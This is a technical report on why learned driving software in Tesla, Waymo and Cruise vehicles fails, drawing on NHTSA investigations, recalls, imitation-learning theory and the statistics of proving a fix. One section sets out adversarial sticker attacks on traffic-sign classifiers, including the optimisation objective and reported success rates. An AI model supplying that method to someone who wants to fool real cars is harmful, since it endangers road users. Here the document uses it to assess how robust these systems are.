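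NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed. Following distance helps explain the lack of collisions. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind takes a second and a half to react, the gap shrinks by about 4 metres before that driver brakes. A two-second gap at 70 mph is about 63 metres, though a driver following much more closely would have less margin.

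A car that stops completely on a freeway is much more dangerous. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that was stationary on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assistance engaged, when another vehicle hit it from behind. A nearly identical death had occurred in Florida weeks earlier. Tesla redacted the reasons for both stops, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). Possible explanations include a false detection, a deliberate stop after a driver failed to respond, or something else.

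### Deliberately altered signs

An attacker can use the training method in reverse, by keeping the weights fixed and changing the image. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this with stickers on a stop sign. In simplified form, they searched for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + (1/N) · Σ L(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*).

Here the x_i are N pictures of the sign under different conditions, M confines the pattern to the sticker areas, and T_i fits the pattern to picture x_i. L is the loss of the network f for y*, the wrong class the attacker wants, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. Using many pictures makes the stickers work from more than one distance and angle.

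A research network classified a stop sign with black and white stickers on it as a speed limit sign in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers had cropped the images to the sign before the network received them. A production car also has to find the sign, track it and decide how to respond.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that such attacks could also work outside the laboratory. Altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and the attackers didn't need to know how its network worked. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a larger set of tests that appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, found that existing attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions of certain commercial systems,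 but that overall they succeeded much less often than expected.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. Suppose a sign is visible for 20 frames, stickers have a 90% chance of hiding it in each frame, and the system stores it after one correct reading. If the frames were independent, the attack would succeed only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The same memory could help an attacker make the car detect a fake sign. An attack with a 10% chance of working in each frame would work at least once in 20 frames about 88% of the time. Real frames are correlated, so the true figures would differ, but the success rate per frame is clearly a poor predictor of what the car will do.

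### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

The most detailed public case of degraded camera input is NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that the investigation opened on 17 October 2024 over four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of these crashes, a Tesla killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that she was a 71-year-old woman directing traffic in Arizona after an earlier crash in the glare. Tesla later settled with her family on undisclosed terms.

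On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. A crash rate can't be calculated from these counts. Tesla told NHTSA that it couldn't consistently identify all such crashes because of limits in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

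NHTSA originally asked whether Tesla's FSD reacted properly to poor visibility, and now asks whether the car can recognise that its cameras have degraded and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" for this purpose when it dropped radar. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

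Late warnings matter because the driver is supposed to compensate for the system's mistakes. At 70 mph, a car travels 63 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to react. The driver may also see the road better than the cameras and so have no reason to suspect a problem. Molloy and McDermid warn that even trained drivers may not know whether a sensor or network has degraded.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but this doesn't establish that it would have prevented any of them. NHTSA has doubts about both the original and the updated system. In March 2026, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

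On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One covers two versions of what Tesla calls its "vision failsafe". The agency asked how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the thresholds, and how often the classifiers were right and wrong. It also asked whether Tesla adjusted those thresholds after introducing photon counting, which could change the images the classifiers receive. Another request covers Tesla's efforts since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether these led to more missed detections. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

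The request that attracted the most attention was for an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but the contents are not public. Even if Electrek is right, NHTSA would need to establish whether radar could have changed the outcome of these crashes.

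Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the answers on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and needless braking. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

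## How learned prediction and motion planning fail

A self-driving car can perceive the road accurately and still drive into danger if its prediction or motion planning fails. For example, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. The water swept the car away, but nobody was injured (The Washington Times, 2026).

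### Wrong forecasts of other road users

Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a traffic island and is equally likely to pass 3 metres to the left or 3 metres to the right of its centre. A developer trains a network to forecast the cyclist's sideways position, and penalises each forecast by the square of its distance in metres from the actual position. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the average of the possible positions, which is the centre of the island. Its penalty is always 9. A forecast of 3 metres to the left has a penalty of 0 half the time and 36 the other half, or 18 on average. The network therefore forecasts that the cyclist will ride straight into the island, which almost no cyclist does.

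Developers avoid this by training networks to output several possible paths, each with a probability. The planner then has to account for the unlikely ones. If it ignores paths with a probability below 5%, the car won't prepare for the one driver in 25 who turns without signalling.

Forecasts also depend on what the car does. When it merges into a busy lane, the driver behind may brake if the car moves over decisively and close the gap if it hesitates. A recording shows only one of these responses. If drivers in the recordings usually gave way, the network may forecast that the next driver will too, and the planner may steer the car in front of someone who doesn't.

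In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix wrongly predicted the motion of the same pickup truck and hit it within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle to the lane. Waymo said in its recall announcement that the mismatch between the two trucks' directions had caused the wrong prediction. Vehicles nearly always move roughly along the line in which they point, so either a trained network or a hand-written motion model could make this mistake. Waymo didn't say which kind of model made it.

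### Weighing one hazard against another

Even with correct forecasts, a planner often has to choose between two risky options. A car that stops for water on a fast road may avoid a flood, but another vehicle may hit it from behind. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, q the probability of a rear-end crash if the car stops, and C_w and C_r the harm from each. Stopping is the better choice if

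p · C_w > q · C_r, or equivalently p > q · C_r / C_w.

If driving into deep water does twice as much harm as a rear-end crash, and stopping has a 1% chance (q) of causing such a crash, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water (p) exceeds 0.5%. A planner that wrongly puts q at 10% will stop only when p exceeds 5%. If p is 3%, it will drive on, even though the car has detected the water and estimated its depth as well as anyone could.

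A trained planner learns how to balance such risks implicitly, from its examples or rewards. People drive slowly through puddles far more often than they stop for floods, so a network that imitates them could learn to treat slowing down as the normal response to water. This would fit what happened in San Antonio, but Waymo has not published a cause.

The recall (NHTSA 26E026) covers 3,791 of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. A Waymo spokesperson told The Next Web (2026) that the problem was "specific to higher-speed roadways". The system may have made a poor trade-off between the risk of entering the water and the risk of stopping, which is greater in faster traffic. Waymo named a similar trade-off as one possible cause of its construction-zone recall. Another possible explanation is that a faster car has less time to confirm how deep the water is.

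On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These measures keep cars away from floods but don't change how the software responds to one, so they don't help to identify the component at fault. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), Waymo was still developing the final remedy on 11 May. Waymo trains its planner, so a learned component may well have made the decision to drive onto the flooded road, but the separate layer that checks each trajectory also failed to prevent it.

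### Why small errors compound

The simplest way to train a planner is to have it imitate recordings of good drivers. Researchers call the trained planner a policy, meaning a function that selects an action for each situation, and they call the driver it imitates the expert. Standard machine learning theory assumes that each test example comes from the same source as the training examples and doesn't depend on the network's earlier outputs. This assumption fails in driving, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed the consequences in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

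Suppose the policy steers slightly too far to the right, and the car ends up 40 centimetres closer to the kerb than the expert would have been. The next camera image shows a view that hardly appears in the training data, because the expert rarely drove there. The policy is now more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car still further from familiar views. Here the car's own actions cause the distribution shift.

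The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Divide a drive into T steps, and let e be the probability that the policy chooses a wrong action at any one step while the car is still in situations the expert would have reached. Count a cost of 1 for every step with a wrong action. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected cost of the drive would be

e + e + … + e = eT.

Now assume the worst, that after its first mistake the policy never recovers and gets every later step wrong. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most e, and from then on the policy pays for all T − t + 1 remaining steps, including step t. Adding up the possibilities gives

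expected cost ≤ Σ e · (T − t + 1), for t = 1 to T, = e · T(T + 1)/2.

For long drives this is about eT²/2. If the error rate varies and the mistakes are concentrated near the start, almost every one of them can cost nearly T steps, and the limit rises to eT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result as

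J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e,

where J(π) is the expected cost of the trained policy and J(π*) that of the expert. They add that the bound is tight, meaning that problems exist in which the cost really does grow this fast.

At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000, independent mistakes would produce an average of 0.06 wrong steps per drive. The worst case with a constant error rate produces about 18, or 300 times as many. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the number of wrong steps if mistakes are independent and quadruples it in the worst case.

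Most driving is more forgiving than this. A car that is 40 centimetres off centre can steer back within a second or two, while a car that has pulled out in front of a lorry may have no good action left. Ross and colleagues express the difference with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy has an error rate of e in the situations that it reaches by itself, then

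J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u · T · e.

When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. In the worst case, u is about as large as T, and the cost again grows with the square of T. The e in the second formula is measured in situations that the policy itself causes, so a developer can't find it by testing on recordings of the expert.

### Training on the policy's own mistakes

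Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a training method that collects examples from the situations a policy reaches when it drives. The developer first trains a policy on recordings of an expert. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these examples to the original data, trains a new policy on everything and repeats the process. If a policy drifts towards the kerb, the next one is trained on examples of how to steer away from it.

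In the early rounds, the expert can control the car part of the time, because a poor policy would otherwise spend most of its time in situations a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, with unlimited data in each round, at least one of the policies has an expected cost that grows with T rather than T². The remaining error rate depends on how well a single policy can fit all the collected examples, so the guarantee is weak if the network is too small or its input lacks something the expert could see. The method outperformed earlier ones in tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

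Collecting human corrections for a half-trained driving policy is hard on public roads. The policy can't drive among pedestrians without someone ready to intervene, and people find it difficult to choose the right steering angle while watching a recording, because the recording doesn't respond to their steering. Simulation avoids the danger but may not reproduce real traffic.

Developers can also add synthetic mistakes to the training data. Waymo researchers reported in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that imitation alone was not enough, even with 30 million examples, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. They therefore shifted the recorded car away from its path and trained the network to return to it, and they added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Synthetic mistakes cover only the kinds that developers think of, whereas DAgger trains on those the policy actually makes.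 Reinforcement learning also trains on the consequences of the policy's own actions.

### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can match an expert's actions for the wrong reason. Suppose the training images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, and a network can detect it more easily than it can detect a pedestrian. But when the policy is driving, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a policy that has learned to brake when the light is on may never start braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) used this example and named the problem causal confusion.

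Removing the light from the image isn't enough, because the car's recent speed contains much of the same information. If a driver starts braking once and stops braking once during a minute of driving recorded at ten frames a second, a policy that repeats the previous action matches the driver in 598 of 600 frames, or 99.7%. Its two errors occur at the only moments when the driver made a decision. The same shortcut can leave a car stuck after a stop, because a car that is stationary in one recorded frame is usually still stationary in the next.

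Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this with video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Policies trained on these images predicted the expert's actions well but played worse than policies trained without the cue. To fix this, the researchers trained a policy that could work with different parts of the input hidden, then found out which parts mattered by letting it play or by asking the expert about a few selected situations. ChauffeurNet took a simpler approach, hiding the car's past motion in half of the training examples.

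More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, since the misleading brake light accompanies braking in those too. DAgger can help because it produces situations in which the car is moving, the brake light is off and the expert says to brake.

### Tests in which the car's actions matter

In open-loop testing, developers compare a planner's output with recordings of human driving. The recorded car follows the human driver's path whatever the planner outputs, so errors can't compound. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out the planner's actions and generates the next scene from the result.

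Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems differently. In *Bench2Drive* (2024), Jia and colleagues ran end-to-end driving networks through 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, each about 150 metres long and built around one difficult situation, such as a merge or a pedestrian stepping out. UniAD, an influential research network, had an average open-loop error of 0.73 metres but completed only 16% of the routes in time and without a violation. A version of TCP, an older network, completed 30% despite an average open-loop error of 1.70 metres.

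Results have improved quickly since then. *SimLingo* (2025) reported a success rate of 67% on the same routes and a driving score of 85 out of 100, compared with 46 for UniAD. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and other violations, so a system can score well while failing a third of the routes. If the situations were independent, a system that succeeds 67% of the time would get through five in a row about 14% of the time. Ordinary roads contain far fewer such situations per kilometre, so the 14% figure is not an estimate of crash rates in real traffic.

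In CARLA, the expert that a network learns to imitate is usually a program with direct access to the simulator's data, including the positions of pedestrians hidden behind parked vans. It brakes for people that the camera can't yet show. A network imitating it from images gets examples of braking with no visible cause, and may connect the braking with something irrelevant. *LEAD* (2025) reached a driving score of 95 partly by making the expert's information more similar to the network's. The same problem can arise with human drivers, who may brake because of a siren or a glimpse of movement that isn't in the recording.

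These results come from research networks in a simulator, and commercial systems train on far more data. Still, the results show that low error on recorded driving is poor evidence that a planner can drive.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph.

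Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but it was about the worst available action with a person under the car. The woman's lower legs were still in view of one of the car's cameras, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her after the impact. The car made its final stop only when the unusual motion of one rear wheel led the software to diagnose a faulty wheel sensor.

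Perception and planning both contributed to this failure. The software lost a person it had been tracking moments earlier, then chose a manoeuvre that was safe only if nobody was there. A more cautious design would have kept the car still after any collision with a pedestrian until someone had checked underneath. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their collision response so that they would remain stationary in similar cases.

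Public accounts don't establish which of these parts were learned. The part that failed to classify the woman was probably a trained network. The decision to pull over after certain collisions looks more like a rule that engineers wrote, as does Uber's one-second braking delay. Cruise could change the pull-over decision without waiting for a better detector. The intermediate step, which classified the type of collision, could have been either a trained network or a hand-written rule.

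### Tesla's red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Other reports describe cars that turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or went straight from a turn-only lane.

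At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. A driver whose car has stopped correctly has little reason to expect it to set off before the light changes, so the agency is examining whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene.

Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that investigators took these stops as a sign that the software had recognised the light and then made a bad decision. NHTSA's opening document doesn't state that conclusion, and it includes complaints that cars failed to detect the signal or displayed the wrong colour. A car may stop for a red light and then mistake a green arrow for its own signal, which would be a perception error. Another possible explanation is causal confusion, since a policy could learn to set off when the cars beside it do because they usually move on green. No published evidence confirms either explanation.

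Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there. Repeated failures at one junction suggest a cause specific to the site, such as the position of the signals or a map error. If Tesla's action was to correct a map, the same weakness could remain at other junctions.

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for data that could distinguish between these explanations. By then it had received 62 complaints and identified 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system classified the signals and lane markings, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. The letter also covers violations at railway crossings.

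For an end-to-end system, these answers may be hard to interpret. Tesla's software is end-to-end, so a learned component probably contributed to many of the incidents. The network may also output the traffic light's colour for the driver's screen, but a correct colour there doesn't prove that the driving output depended on it.

Tesla's answers also took time, and in January 2026 the company still had 8,313 records to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for information on Tesla's own tests and software changes to 13 April. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that month that the agency and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations. On 2 September 2026, according to Sina, the case was still a preliminary evaluation,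 the first stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

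## When a fix to learned driving behaviour counts as a fix

Engineers can respond to a dangerous driving pattern by correcting a written rule, retraining a learned component, adding a check outside that component, or keeping the car away from the conditions in which it fails. Companies often do several of these at once and call the result a software update. Each remedy leaves a different risk, so each requires different evidence that the car has been repaired.

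### Four remedies

Driving behaviour is easiest to correct when it comes from a written rule, such as Uber's one-second braking delay. Engineers can delete the rule and read the new code to confirm that the delay is gone in every situation. They still have to deal with whatever the rule was preventing, which in Uber's case was violent manoeuvres after false alarms.

Retraining changes a network's weights, usually using added examples of the situations in which it failed. Nobody can read the new weights and confirm that the weakness is gone, so the evidence has to come from tests.

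An outside check leaves the learned component unchanged and blocks some of its outputs. For example, a rule could reject any path that crosses a line of traffic cones. This rule is useless if perception misses the cones, so a check with its own source of information protects against more failures. That source could be a road authority's list of planned closures or a person looking at the car's camera images.

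The last remedy is to narrow the operational design domain, as Waymo did by keeping its cars off flood-prone fast roads. A car that never uses freeways can't enter a freeway work zone, so this remedy takes effect at once and needs little testing. But it doesn't make the car better at recognising a closed lane, and the company loses business. When the company wants to widen the domain again, the hard question is whether the car can handle the roads it was kept off.

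### Why retraining can miss its target

A network uses the same weights for every scene, so a change that corrects one output also alters others. A toy model with three weights can illustrate this. It rates traffic cones, flashing lights and a closure sign from 0 to 1, multiplies each rating by a weight, and classifies the lane as closed if the sum exceeds 0.5. All three weights start at 0.2. If cones and flashing lights are each rated 1 and there is no sign, the lane scores 0.4 and the car drives in.

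A developer now retrains the model on that scene. Each weight rises in proportion to its influence on the score:

w ← w + η · x,

where x is the list of cues in the scene and the step size η is 0.2. The weights for cones and lights go up to 0.4. The weight for signs stays at 0.2, because the scene contained no sign. In any other scene x′, the score changes by

Δs(x′) = η · (x · x′),

where x · x′ means multiplying the two scenes' values for each cue and adding up the products.

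| Scene | Cones | Lights | Sign | Score before | Score after | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane behind cones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Closed |
| Ramp with only a closure sign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Closed |
| Tow truck beside an open lane | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Open |

The retrained model recognises the lane behind cones but still misses the closed ramp. It also classifies the open lane beside the tow truck as closed, which it did not do before.

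In a real network, roughly the same formula holds for small steps, with the gradients of the score in place of the cues. Developers guard against new failures by keeping old examples in the training data and rerunning a library of past scenarios after each update. An update can still do harm while reducing the total number of failures. If it fixes 80 of the 100 failures in a library of 10,000 scenarios but breaks 20 scenarios that used to pass, the total falls to 40, yet the 20 new failures may be more dangerous than the 80 it fixed.

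An update can also cause problems elsewhere in the software. If engineers tuned a planning rule to the old network's forecasts, the rule can produce a different action when the forecasts change, even if the new ones are more accurate on average.

### Freeway work zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway in Phoenix. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA (26E035).

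The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The remedy was still in development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall in June. WIRED's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* quotes Waymo's reply that it had found "an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving. Nobody reported a collision or an injury in these events.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slow the car down when it might be in one. The better recognition probably came from retraining, though Waymo doesn't specify this in its report. Waymo also narrowed the cars' operating domain by keeping them out of planned work zones, and made it easier for remote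 staff to help a car that had entered one.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the later recall documents that robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo made an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that road crews had marked with cones for construction on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another robotaxi tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

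California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The spokesperson added that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. The ban will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

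Waymo responded that the Burlingame incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". The company planned to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. KQED reports that the California order covers testing as well as passenger service.

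On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall (26E086) for 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) cites Waymo's statement that nobody had reported a collision or injury in the closed-lane events. A separate recall that day followed a collision in which a robotaxi was obeying an officer's hand signals at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for hand signals on 6 November, but at the end of the month it was still working on a final remedy for closed lanes, and the cars will stay off freeways until that remedy is ready.

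The public record contains 13 entries into closed lanes in April and May and 11 in October and November. These totals aren't enough to tell whether the June update helped, because they don't include how many closed lanes the cars avoided. The update may have prevented many entries, but not enough to satisfy California or, eventually, Waymo.

### Stopped school buses

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the school-bus failure to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify its own car as blocking the school bus it had just stopped for. The car then set off again while the bus still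 had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the conflict between the two features that month. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked the problem to 12 traffic citations, the last from 14 November, and to no collisions.

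By the time of the recall, Waymo regarded the problem as largely solved. The company believed the update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). It refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

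The school district in Austin, Texas, had reasons to disagree. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the robotaxi was still in the road. The district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the incidents had continued after the recall.

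In one of the later incidents, at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

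On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, a review of whether an earlier recall of 2,895 Waymo vehicles had worked. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the recall's software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) takes these figures from the agency's filing, in which the total number of incidents is confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the same number of vehicles and adds six violations recorded by schools in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

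The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer and the fleet grew. Suppose there were ten school weeks with the original problem and 35 after the update. If the update cut the rate from three incidents a week to one, there would be 30 incidents before it and 35 after it. But the later incidents rule out a complete repair, if that means that the cars no longer pass stopped school buses.

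Waymo's recall targeted only the conflict between the prediction change and the priority feature. Waymo attributed 12 citations to that conflict, while the Austin district counted every illegal pass. An update could remove the conflict entirely, and the car could still pass a stopped bus for other reasons and endanger a child crossing the road.

### How much testing a repair needs

Suppose a hypothetical fleet illegally passes one in every 1,000 stopped school buses it encounters. After an update, the cars handle the next 200 buses correctly. This is almost no evidence that the update fixed the problem, because an update that changed nothing would produce the same record 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰).

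In general, if p is the chance of a violation in each encounter and the encounters are independent, the probability of no violation in n encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. To find it, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms of both sides:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

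To show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 1,000, the fleet needs about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. Showing a tenfold improvement, to one in 10,000, would take about 30,000. If a single violation occurs during the test, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 4,700 encounters.

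If the cars in one city meet 100 stopped school buses per school day, they will take 30 school days to reach 3,000 encounters. If the update did nothing, they would make about three more illegal passes in that time, with children nearby. Developers can get results faster in simulation, but only for the kinds of encounter they have built into it. They can also replay old incidents through the new software to see whether it handles those cases, but this gives only an estimate of what would have happened next. Tesla's estimate for its visibility update has this weakness.

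The formula also depends on counting the trials correctly. Seven robotaxis driving between the same cones on the same day are closer to one trial than seven, so counting by day makes more sense here. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, 98 days before the first incident in the November recall. Even if all 98 days had been free of incidents, the upper bound would be 3/98, or about one day with incursions in every 33. The spring had three such days within about five and a half weeks, so a summer without incidents would have been decent evidence of improvement but weak evidence that the problem was gone.

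Strictly, the count has to restart with every release. Developers can carry over some of the earlier evidence if they can show that a change doesn't affect the behaviour in question. That is hard to show. In the August 2025 release, a change to how the cars predicted what other road users would do also altered the cars' behaviour at school buses.

Missing data weakens the result further. If only a share c of violations leads to a citation, a period without citations supports an upper bound of

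p ≈ 3/(c · n).

There were about 100 school days between the end of March and early November, so the invented city would have had about 10,000 encounters. If every violation led to a citation, Waymo's clean record since March would put the rate below 0.3 per 1,000. If only a quarter did, the upper limit would be 1.2 per 1,000, and the original rate of one per 1,000 would still be possible. To judge Waymo's real claim, an outsider would need the number of encounters and an estimate of how many violations the bus cameras and police miss.

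### Other explanations for the repeated incidents

The two cases fit the view that learned behaviour is hard to repair. Waymo knew about each problem, had the recordings and could update every car within weeks, but the behaviour still came back. Retraining that worked for some work zones and not for others would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes.

One possibility is a hand-written priority. According to Waymo's first freeway recall, the cars may have given too much weight to other hazards in the spring. If engineers had set that weight as a number in the planner, they might have corrected it for the hazards involved in May and left it too high for others. The original school-bus failure looks even more like a clash of priorities. The prediction method that changed was probably a trained network, but the feature for not blocking buses seems to be a hand-written rule,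 and the recall remedy reversed an order of priority.

The requirements may also have been incomplete. Waymo's June recall concerned construction zones, while its November recall concerned closed freeway lanes in general. A team that had specified and tested only construction zones might never have considered a line of patrol cars holding back traffic. This explanation fits the three cars near Burlingame less well, because they entered lanes with cones and active construction, which the June update was supposed to cover. Those three cars are the best evidence in either case for a lasting weakness in recognition or in the trade-off between hazards.

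The January incident in Austin suggests human error rather than a failure of learning. The car had stopped and asked a Waymo agent about a bus with its stop arms out, and the agent's wrong answer turned a safe action into an unsafe one. The software can still be at fault for asking the question or accepting the answer, but more training images would not correct the agent's mistake. Waymo could train its agents better or add a rule that the car stays stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm.

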